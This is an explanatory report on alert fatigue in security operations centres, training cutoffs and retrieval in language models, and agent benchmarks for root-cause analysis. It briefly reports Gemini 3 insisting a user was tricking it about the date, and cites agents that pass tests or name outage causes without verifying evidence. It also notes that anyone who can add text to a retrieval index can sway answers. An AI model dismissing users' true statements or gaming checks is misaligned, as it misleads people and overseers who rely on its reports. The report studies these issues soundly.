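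| Earlier alerts | The same alert came every Sunday | Nobody may have checked those either |

If the records agree, the analyst closes the alert and notes the reason. If the machine also contacted 50 machines outside the planned range, the analyst passes the alert to the second tier. If the administrator never entered the scan in the calendar, the analyst may have to wait until Monday to ask them about it.

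### Where the 99% comes from

Academics generally believed that security operations centers (SOCs) had a serious problem with false alerts, but an earlier interview study had found that analysts did not consider it significant. To resolve this contradiction, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners online, then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, mostly for about an hour each.

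The survey showed the same contradiction. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened. But when asked whether current intrusion detection systems were inadequate, six said yes, seven said no and seven were neutral.

The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts at one SOC that were false positives. Taken literally, it implies a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1%, not a false alarm rate of 99%. Two survey respondents gave figures for their own work that imply PPVs of 1% and 25%.

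An incident responder at another SOC said many such alerts were "benign triggers", nuisance alerts that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation in that organisation, like the Sunday scan. One interviewee described a rule that correctly identified outdated versions of Java. Many companies knowingly kept those versions, so the rule produced a large number of alerts that nobody intended to act on.

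Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. The evidence for "mostly" is thin, because the 99% came from one SOC and the clearest statement that benign triggers are very common came from another. But the distinction between benign triggers and false alerts helps to explain the survey, since analysts can be tired of the alerts without thinking that the tool works badly. It also affects the remedy, because a vendor can reduce false alerts by making detection more accurate, but reducing benign triggers requires information about the customer.

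Some alerts are hard to classify as correct or false. One retailer set off an alert every time it sold a "drop table", apparently a kind of folding side table, because the same words are a database command that attackers use. The alert is correct if the rule is meant to find those words, and false if it is meant to find attacks on a database. The SOC could not switch the rule off, because the next match might be a real attack.

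### What analysts need to know about the organisation

The interviews include several examples of context gaps. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. An analyst was misled when a network went quiet on a Friday, which was a day off in the customer's country. Another analyst described a flood of unusual traffic that even the networking staff at the next desks could not explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling either team.

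Outside providers have a larger context gap because they know only what the customer shares. Some government customers keep their network diagrams classified, so an analyst may never see the one that would settle an alert. Analysts at these firms also worry about missing something, and one engineer said they pass many doubtful alerts to the customer to be safe. The customer has the context to judge these alerts, but ends up with many of the unwanted ones it was paying the provider to handle.

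An experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez supports the analysts' emphasis on local knowledge. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports their finding that general expertise helped people judge simulated alerts, but that knowledge of the particular network improved accuracy more.

Alahmadi's team recruited participants through senior managers, and most of the SOCs were in Britain and served the security industry. The interviews are good evidence that benign triggers exist and of how analysts deal with them, but not of how common they are.

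### Counting benign triggers at one research centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA had 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and its security operations centre has nine members. Even 24,000 would be about 2,700 per person, or one every 11 seconds of an eight-hour shift. From 2020, a router therefore handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address responsible.

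Two of the SOC's analysts helped the researchers to sort the alerts from 2020 to 2022 by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign triggers | At least 49% |
| Attacks that failed | At least 27% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Yang and colleagues link only about 0.01% of alerts to successful attacks, and nearly all of those came from a single incident.

The 49% is a cautious count because it includes only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause, but the definition is broad. More than a third of these benign triggers were notices of failed logging or newly added equipment, which did not suggest an attack. Without them, benign triggers make up about 30% of all alerts. Another third came from outside testers the centre had hired, who were mostly checking for one widely publicised software flaw in early 2022. This single programme of tests accounted for about one alert in six over the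 whole period.

Scheduled internal scans caused 194,518 alerts, which the team could identify because it had a list of the scanners. Scanning alerts also came from 384 internal addresses that were not on the list. Some of these belonged to scanners that other departments had set up without properly informing the SOC, or that SOC staff had failed to document. One apparent outside attacker turned out to be a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router. In cases like these, checking the alert against the list would have made a harmless scan look more suspicious.

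These results come from one research centre, whose network is unusually open to outside users, and they exclude alerts from individual machines. A bank could have a very different mix of alerts.

### Whether analysts stop responding

In 2013, intruders stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected their malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alert to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that earlier false alerts may have made the Minneapolis team sceptical. The case is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, though nobody has shown that earlier false alerts were the reason for the inaction.

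In one case in the Illinois data, the SOC's network monitoring did detect somebody with an internal account using the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency, although only one of that day's 24,921 alerts concerned the misuse. The SOC had written a rule for this kind of activity after an earlier case raised no alert. Yang and colleagues could examine the combinations of alerts produced by three successful attacks, and all three combinations were unusual. A rare alert may therefore get attention even when most alerts are harmless, though three attacks are too few to establish this.

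Neither study measured how response rates changed with the share of unwanted alerts, but the interviews show that analysts trust some alerts more than others. They had little respect for commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and kept the reasoning secret, and much more for alerts that combined several sources of evidence under rules they had written for their own network. An analyst who wrote a rule knows what sets it off, which may matter as much as the rule's accuracy.

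### AI tools in 2026

Only two of the 20 practitioners surveyed in the 2022 study used machine-learning tools. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of organisations in a survey of 536 security and IT practitioners were using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. But 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The most common complaints included false alerts, difficulty recognising new threats, and confident answers that were wrong.

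As the figure rose from 45% to 63%, the share of organisations using AI grew even faster, so more people had the chance to notice shortcomings. The rise therefore does not show that the tools got worse.

Respondents also reported how often an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction in the past year. About two-thirds said at least once, and 9% said more than 20 times. These answers depend on memory and on how much each team used AI. Twenty bad suggestions could be a small fraction of a large team's queries or most of a small team's.

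When asked which decisions they would trust AI to make without human involvement, 49% of respondents chose classifying threats, compared with 30% for confirming that a threat was real and 29% for judging unusual behaviour. The last two tasks often depend on knowing what is normal in the organisation, so the lower figures are consistent with AI tools lacking local context, though the survey had no direct question about this.

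Several parties had a commercial interest in the results. SANS (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and other companies that sell security products. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, a security company. SANS sells training, and the report recommends more of it. The reported shortcomings are somewhat more credible because sponsors that sell AI tools have little to gain from such findings.

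A separate 2026 SANS survey focused on SOCs. *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a page from Elastic, which sells security software, reports that 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge* reports that the 444 practitioners surveyed complained of too many unconnected alerts and too little shared context.

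Field tests would be better evidence than surveys, but few exist. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications on screening security alerts. Only a few of the 87 core studies among them tested a system in a working SOC, and most of the others relied on public datasets or simulations.

### Attaching the missing records

The simplest remedy is to fetch the relevant records automatically, which SOCs call enrichment. In the scanning example, the alert would include the machine's owner and purpose, the account that started the job, and any planned work. The analyst could then check in seconds what might otherwise take half an hour to look up. Central systems already do some of this, but enrichment depends on complete and accurate records, so it would not have explained the undocumented scanners in Illinois.

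An organisation can also use these records to suppress alerts, but it should define the exception narrowly. If the SOC ignores every alert from the scanner, an intruder who takes over that machine can act unnoticed. Ignoring only scans run at the planned time, under the usual account and within the planned range removes most of the unwanted alerts, while other activity still raises an alert.

Better rules can reduce alerts before anyone needs to look up records. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused much more work if they did not limit repeated alerts or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. Broad rules, which engineers write to catch more attacks, also caused more work. The researchers applied their design principles at a SOC and report less work with no loss of coverage.

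### ContextBuddy and what to look up

Attaching every available record means the analyst has to find the one that matters. Experienced analysts may know where to look without being able to explain how they decide. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 SOC employees real alerts from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but seldom gave a correct justification. This looks like tacit knowledge, although some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

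Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, present an assistant that learns from what analysts look up, so nobody has to explain anything. It works in three steps:

1. The software records which types of information analysts request for each alert and what they decide.
2. A model learns to imitate these choices. In the method that worked best, one part of the model proposes choices while another tries to distinguish them from the analysts' own, and the first part improves until the two are hard to tell apart.
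3. When a new alert arrives, the assistant suggests which information to examine.

The assistant presents evidence for and against each possible type of event instead of recommending a verdict. Singh and colleagues chose this design partly because people can rely too heavily on an AI's recommendations.

Singh and colleagues had no suitable records from real analysts, so they trained software agents to play that role. The agents classified events from two public datasets of network traffic and could request information such as packet counts. ContextBuddy learned from their requests and then assisted the same agents with new events. This reduced missed attacks by 1.5% on one dataset and 10% on the other.

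The researchers then tested ContextBuddy with 13 people who were not SOC analysts. When ContextBuddy suggested information once, at the start, their accuracy improved by 21.1% and they took 24% less time. Results were mixed when the person and ContextBuddy took turns suggesting information.

The study provides little evidence about trust among analysts. The software agents' confidence rose by 2% to 3% with the assistant's help, but this confidence is a calculated number rather than an attitude. The thirteen beginners in the study also had much more to gain from suggestions than an analyst who already knows where to look.

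The experiment also did not test the kind of context that explains benign triggers. All the information came from network traffic, which would not show that an administrator had planned a scan. Yang and colleagues write that they know of no public dataset that labels benign triggers separately. A real deployment could include the asset inventory and change calendar among the assistant's suggestions, but it would first need records of analysts using those sources.

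### Showing confidence in terms of cost

Detection models usually give a probability with each alert, but analysts also need to know how high it must be to justify an investigation. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley recommends checking AI output in proportion to how serious an error would be. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display based on a similar idea. It would first correct the model's probability to match how often attacks occur, then recommend an investigation above the same cost-based threshold as for the chemical plant alarms. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alert, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

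Chowdhury and Tanvir compared this threshold with two others on a public dataset, using two detection models. The 70% threshold represents an analyst who sees an uncorrected probability and acts only when it is high. Losses are measured in units of one false alert.

| Model | Threshold | Missed attacks | False alerts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
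| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9%, corrected | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9%, corrected | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The lower threshold greatly reduced missed attacks but produced 50% to 57% more false alerts than the 50% threshold. That is a good trade at these costs if the SOC has enough analysts, but a busy SOC may not be able to investigate the extra alerts.

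The simulation tested only the thresholds, not the display. It involved no people and assumed that analysts would follow each threshold exactly. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 participants but have not yet run it. Their display also marks probabilities near 50% as uncertain and recommends investigating those alerts, but this never changes a decision here because those probabilities are already above 9%.

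Attacks are also far more common in the dataset than in a real SOC. If the model's probabilities match the dataset, they will be much too high in a SOC like the Illinois centre, where about one alert in 10,000 belongs to a successful attack. By this rule, investigating an average alert there would be worthwhile only if missing an attack cost roughly 10,000 times as much as an investigation, which might be true of a serious breach.

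### When AI closes alerts before anyone sees them

A more drastic way to reduce the load is to let AI close alerts it judges harmless, so they never reach an analyst. In the SANS survey, 37% of practitioners were confident in AI's decisions about sorting alerts without human involvement, and 7% of AI users described their systems as fully autonomous.

In another invented example, a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a week, ten of which come from real attacks. Its analysts have time to investigate 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find one attack on average. If an AI filter first closes 9,000 alerts, including two real ones, the analysts can investigate the remaining 1,000 and find eight attacks. The PPV of the alerts they receive rises from 0.1% to 0.8%.

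The filter has clearly helped, even though real analysts would do better than choosing at random. Analysts may also get better at judging the remaining alerts. The 2023 paper on false alarm rates cites an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people trained on alerts that were 52% true later made fewer errors of both kinds than people trained on alerts that were 12% true.

Nobody knows about the two attacks whose alerts the filter closed. Before the filter was installed, an analyst might have found either one by chance or while investigating something else. If the company changes its network and the filter starts closing five real alerts a week instead of two, the queue will look almost the same. The analysts may even trust the filter more as the weeks pass without complaints.

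Maintenance staff can find mistakes by inspecting a random sample of dismissed alerts, but attacks are usually too rare for this to work well for security analysts. If analysts re-examine 100 of the 9,000 closed alerts each week, they have only about a 2% chance of finding either of the two real attacks. For an even chance, they would have to re-examine about 2,600, which is more than they have time for.

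Staged attacks are a more efficient check. The organisation can hire testers to imitate intruders, then count how many of the resulting alerts the filter closes. But testers were among the most common benign triggers in Illinois, and the filter may have learned to close alerts from the usual ones, so they should work from unfamiliar machines and at unannounced times. Analysts can also concentrate their checks on unusual closed alerts instead of sampling all closed alerts equally.

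Few organisations measure what their AI misses. Bromiley reports that 45% track savings in time and cost, but only 25% track the share of real threats that the AI catches. The report also finds that 41% run AI alongside their older systems, which can reveal some threats the AI misses, but not those the older systems miss too.

Many organisations would therefore learn of a wrongly closed alert only after an attack had done damage, and perhaps not from their SOC. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the Illinois study raised no relevant network alert, and the affected account holders discovered two of them. Investigations there took 53 days on average, and the centre regularly deleted some of its largest logs to save space. A SOC that lets AI close alerts needs to keep each closed alert and the data behind the decision long enough for investigators to find out whether the AI dismissed an early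 warning.

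## Language models and events after their training

The explanation for a harmless security alert is often in someone's calendar or log. A language model's context gap is broader and covers everything that has happened since its training cutoff.

The cutoff exists because developers must collect text before training a model on it, then test the model before releasing it. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists a stated cutoff of 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. The model was already four months out of date at release.

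### Why the stated cutoff can mislead

A model may not have learned about everything up to its stated cutoff equally well. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well several open models predicted the text of each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicted best. One model, RedPajama, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

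Training data can contain more old copies of a web page than new ones. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose newest releases still contain many old pages. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it often misses copies that differ only slightly, for example in their citation numbers. The old version of a fact that changed in 2022 may therefore appear a dozen times as often as the new one.

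Developers can counteract this by repeating the newest version in the training data. The Pile, an older training dataset, included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff in that month. A model trained on the Pile without the duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff.

To test more recent models, Li and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions about finance for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The models had to answer without searching. The table gives the month in which each model's accuracy stopped falling.

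| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 for some subjects | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

These dates mark the end of the decline in accuracy, and none is earlier than the stated cutoff. But Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. The decline ended in March 2026 for market-wide price movements, in June for industries and supply chains, and in August for economic policy. Some of the measured dates may be slightly late, because a fact can circulate among professionals before the month the researchers assigned to it.

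Li and colleagues also asked models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the right figure for 87% of the results published before its decline began, but for only 31% of those published after the decline ended. To check whether the later questions were harder, they also tested an older model, whose accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points.

Medical knowledge seems to fade gradually too. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5, on current medical guidelines. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes earlier research that traced outdated medical answers to training data full of older literature, the same problem as with Wikipedia.

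### Why a model may have the wrong date

A language model has no clock. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are the same every day, so other software has to put the date in the input. Otherwise, the model can only estimate the date from its training text, which is already months old.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Stanford researchers van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year. They also gave models phrases such as "In 2024 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The year at which the tense switches is the one the model's grammar treats as the present. In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the switch came within about 10 months of the end of the training data on average.

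Putting a different year in the instructions changed the models' answers but seldom their verb tenses. One small model, which the researchers had trained to use such an instruction, gave the right year for 95% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched the year for only 2%. The best of the other models they tested matched tenses for 53%. A model that gives today's date correctly may therefore still write about last month's events as if they were still in the future.

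The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy met an extreme case when he tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. He wrote on X that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025", as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. Karpathy explained, "I forgot to turn on the 'Google Search' tool," as reported in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. With search on, the model confirmed his headlines and replied, "My internal clock was wrong."

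Karpathy's headlines and the search results contained some of the same information, but Gemini 3 accepted it only from the search tool. One conversation is not enough to establish why, but developers may have trained the model to resist users' false claims, and a true report of an event after the training cutoff can look just like a false one.

Users of Google's developer forum described a similar problem in a thread called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. One user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the consumer web app but the wrong year in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another explained that the web app gives the model tools such as search. A model's behavior in one product is therefore a weak guide to its behavior in another.

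Including a date in the input can also lead a model to use newer facts it has learned. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models gave an outdated answer although they had also learned the newer one. Adding a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. A date cannot help with a fact that was never in the training data.

### A test made from each day's news

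Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, present a test called Daily Oracle that stays current because software writes new questions from each day's news. It selects six articles a day from US outlets such as CNN and NPR, three at random and three about the most widely covered stories. For each article, a language model then does four things:

1. It summarises what was new on the day of publication.
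2. It writes two true-or-false questions and two multiple-choice questions.
3. It adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
4. It scores each question on seven criteria, such as whether the answer was unavailable before publication, and discards those with fewer than 13 of 14 points.

One question, for example, asks for the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone as of May 2024 and offers four ranges.

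The published results cover 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. When the models were given no articles, their average accuracy fell from 65% to 51% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, it fell from 58% to 52%.

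Questions about events before a model's training cutoff test what it learned, while questions about later events require a forecast. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it. But the accuracy of all the models tested fell faster from around September 2021, although their stated cutoffs ranged from 2021 to 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because training datasets contain more text from before that date. Accuracy could also fall if the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked for this in their own test by giving the questions to four older models. Their accuracy stayed close to 25%, so the later questions had not become harder to guess.

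Dai and colleagues then gave the models up to five articles per question, all published before the answer was known. The articles helped Mixtral 8x7B, and newer articles helped it more. But Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles that predated its training cutoff than with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse with articles, perhaps because irrelevant ones interfered with what it had learned.

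When the models received the article containing the answer, their accuracy approached 90%. Most still did worse on newer articles, even though they now only had to read the text. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated internal representations, meaning that the models had learned how people write about the world from older text.

### How retrieval works, and where it fails

Retrieval adds documents to the input automatically. Suppose that last month a regulator cut the maximum daily dose of a drug from 40 mg to 20 mg for patients with kidney disease, and a pharmacist asks an assistant for the maximum dose for such a patient.

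1. **Forming the query.** The software turns the question into search terms. If it searches only for the drug's name and "maximum dose", it may find the limit for patients in general.
2. **Searching.** A search engine looks through an index, a stored copy of documents prepared for searching. If nobody has updated the index for two months, it does not contain the regulator's notice.
3. **Ranking.** The engine scores the documents and keeps the top few. A common method, BM25, favours documents that repeat the words in the query, so an old page that names the drug many times may outrank a short notice.
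4. **Placing text in the input.** The software copies passages from the top documents into the model's input. Dai and colleagues kept only the first 512 words of each article, and a similar limit would lose a dose that appears on the notice's second page.
5. **Answering.** The model writes an answer based on the passages and on what it learned in training. It may still answer 40 mg.

If each of the five steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five work only 77% of the time. The pharmacist sees only the answer, but a developer can find the step that failed by saving the query, the search results and the passages. If the notice was never in the index, for example, a better model would not help.

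The passages may also contradict each other, as when an old leaflet gives 40 mg and the notice gives 20 mg. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a model often repeated an outdated fact from a supplied text even though the correction was in the same input. *MillStone* (2025) describes a study by Su and colleagues in which larger models favoured evidence later in the input. The order in which the software pastes the leaflet and the notice could therefore affect the dose the pharmacist sees.

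### When the document and the training disagree

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured what models do when a supplied document contradicts what they learned. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one that contained the answer. They also altered the answer in the document, for example by doubling a dose. In some cases, only the document was right, and in others, only the model's first answer was right.

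| Model | Kept its wrong answer when the document was right | Copied the document's wrong answer when its own was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 7% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 4% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 63% |

The models often changed a right answer when given a wrong page, but seldom kept a wrong answer when given a correct page. For a pharmacist, a wrong page in the index may therefore be more dangerous than a model that ignores a correct one.

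Models also generally followed a document less when its value was further from the answer they gave without it, or when they had assigned their own answer a high probability. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 30 mg with the correct document and 45 mg when the researchers changed the document to say 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg.

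This tendency protects against misprints but causes trouble after a large, real change. If a regulator cuts a dose to a tenth, the correct new figure looks like a misprint. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes research that points to a related problem. Supplied text influenced models least on facts that change over time, which are the facts for which people most need retrieval.

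How often models follow a passage that conflicts with their training varies widely between experiments. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models kept their learned answer 47% of the time in a 2021 study that swapped names in a passage, but followed the passage 96% of the time in a later study that used fluent, specially written text. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Newer models can still give up correct answers. In one test the paper cites, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about learned knowledge fell from 89% to 34% when the input contained plausible but conflicting text.

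### Retrieval, retraining and editing

Retrieval is the fastest remedy, because a new fact becomes available as soon as it enters the index. It also works with private text, such as the hospital notes in the sepsis system at UCSD. Each question takes more computation, since the software has to search and the model has to process a longer input. Retrieval also leaves the model's outdated knowledge in place, and anyone who can add text to the index can influence the answers. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* found that a model adopted a false update nearly as readily as a true one when the update named the question.

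Retraining from scratch can update everything the model learned, but it is slow, and Cheng and colleagues consider it too expensive for keeping up with sources that change constantly. The new model also starts to go out of date immediately, and its training data may again contain more old copies of those sources than new ones.

A cheaper option is to continue training an existing model on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tried this with six small models and tested them on questions made with Daily Oracle's method. The questions came from pages published after the new training text, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Five of the six improved, but the average gain was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

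Editing changes a small part of the model's weights to replace a single fact. Each edit takes little time and computing power, but somebody has to know which fact changed, and the edit often does not carry over to questions that need several steps of reasoning. After an edit to the drug's maximum dose, a model might answer 20 mg when asked directly but still approve two 15 mg tablets a day. Van Adrichem's team similarly found that edits to the year a model stated barely changed its verb tenses, and vice versa.

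For a dose that changed last month, retrieval is the practical choice, with retraining every so often to update the rest.

### Whether dates and sources help users

None of these experiments measured how people used the answers, so they do not show whether dates and sources help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, because a pharmacist who sees that a dose comes from a 2023 leaflet has a reason to look for a newer one, and a link makes that check quicker.

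But a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When a model copies an error from a document and links to it, the linked document contains the same error and appears to confirm the answer. In the drone experiment, explanations made people more likely to give up a correct judgement when the system was wrong, and links could have the same effect.

Displaying the model's stated cutoff could mislead people too. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 but an effective cutoff of 2022 for the tax code. Asking the model what it knows is no substitute, because *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that models' claims to know financial facts did not match their accuracy.

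A useful experiment would give pharmacists a mix of current and outdated answers, show dates and sources to a randomly chosen half of the pharmacists, and count separately how many right answers they accepted and how many wrong ones they rejected. The date shown should be the document's publication date, because retrieving a 2023 leaflet today does not make it more current.

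## Language-model agents inside organisations

Much of what an organisation's staff write is private, so it is missing from a language model's training data even if it is years older than the training cutoff. Retrieval can supply some of it, but a single search may miss the relevant document. An agent, which is a language model that calls tools in a loop, can keep searching. The model selects a tool, such as a file search or database query, software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then selects the next step or gives an answer.

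An agent newly deployed in a company may have access to all the code and still lack most of what the staff know. It has no record of the unwritten rule against changing the payment system on a Friday, or of why engineers rejected a simpler design three years ago. It may also lack information about which team owns a service or which setting somebody changed this morning. New employees lack these facts too, but they pick them up from colleagues over months. An agent starts each task without them unless other software stores them.

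### A trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested AI tools with developers who had plenty of this knowledge. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

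The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

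Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One is that developers rely on undocumented knowledge of their code that the AI tools lacked. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and said it edited the wrong places. Another knew that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, but found this very hard to convey to the model.

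These are the developers' own explanations, and the trial did not test them, because it randomised access to AI, not context. Developers also lost more time on tasks in which they rated themselves expert. That fits the explanation, but experts have less to gain from any help, and the researchers warn that such subgroups are too small for firm conclusions. Sometimes it was the developer who lacked context. In one project, the AI found a helper function for tests that the developer had not known about.

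The tools in this trial are now old. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks, so that trial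 may have had a milder form of this problem.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but its data do not show why. Newer agents may find more of the missing context by searching the code, or they may simply write better code.

### Finding the cause of an outage

When a company's website fails, an on-call engineer has to find the cause quickly, and companies have begun to use agents for this. The evidence is mainly telemetry, the data that software records about its own operation. Metrics are numbers measured at regular intervals, such as a server's processor use every minute. Logs are messages the software writes as it runs, such as "connection refused". Traces follow a single request between services and show how long each step took. Modern software often consists of dozens of small services, so an overloaded database can first show up as a slow checkout page.

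*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. For each question, the model is given a half-hour window and must identify the component that failed, the time the failure began, the reason, or a combination of these. An answer with any part wrong scores nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first did best, solving 11% of cases with an agent that wrote code to analyse the data. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents reached 45% with GPT-5.5 and 46% with GLM-5.2.

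IBM's ITBench includes similar tasks. The version in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system for running services across many machines. The agent receives a snapshot of the telemetry, the alerts and a map of the services. In one incident, customers could not reach a site's front page, and the configuration files contained a network rule that blocked all traffic to it. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. An agent that finds them all is scored on the share of its listed causes that are correct, so listing one right cause and one wrong one scores 50%.

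Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 47% at the launch in May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview at 55.6%.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 scored 45% on OpenRCA and 46% on ITBench-AA, but 92% on *RCA Bench*, which was made by the software vendor Edge Delta. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got full marks on that benchmark. *SREGym* (2026) reports that agents often gave correct diagnoses but lost the point because their wording did not match the expected label.

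On ITBench-AA, listing the tool that the testers used to inject a fault counts as an error, even though that tool did cause the fault. What counts as a "root cause" is a convention, and an agent may not have been told what it is.

Agents can also reach the right answer for poor reasons. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a successor to OpenRCA in which agents often named the correct cause of a failure without evidence connecting the two. It also cites research on coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the solutions that passed the tests, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process.

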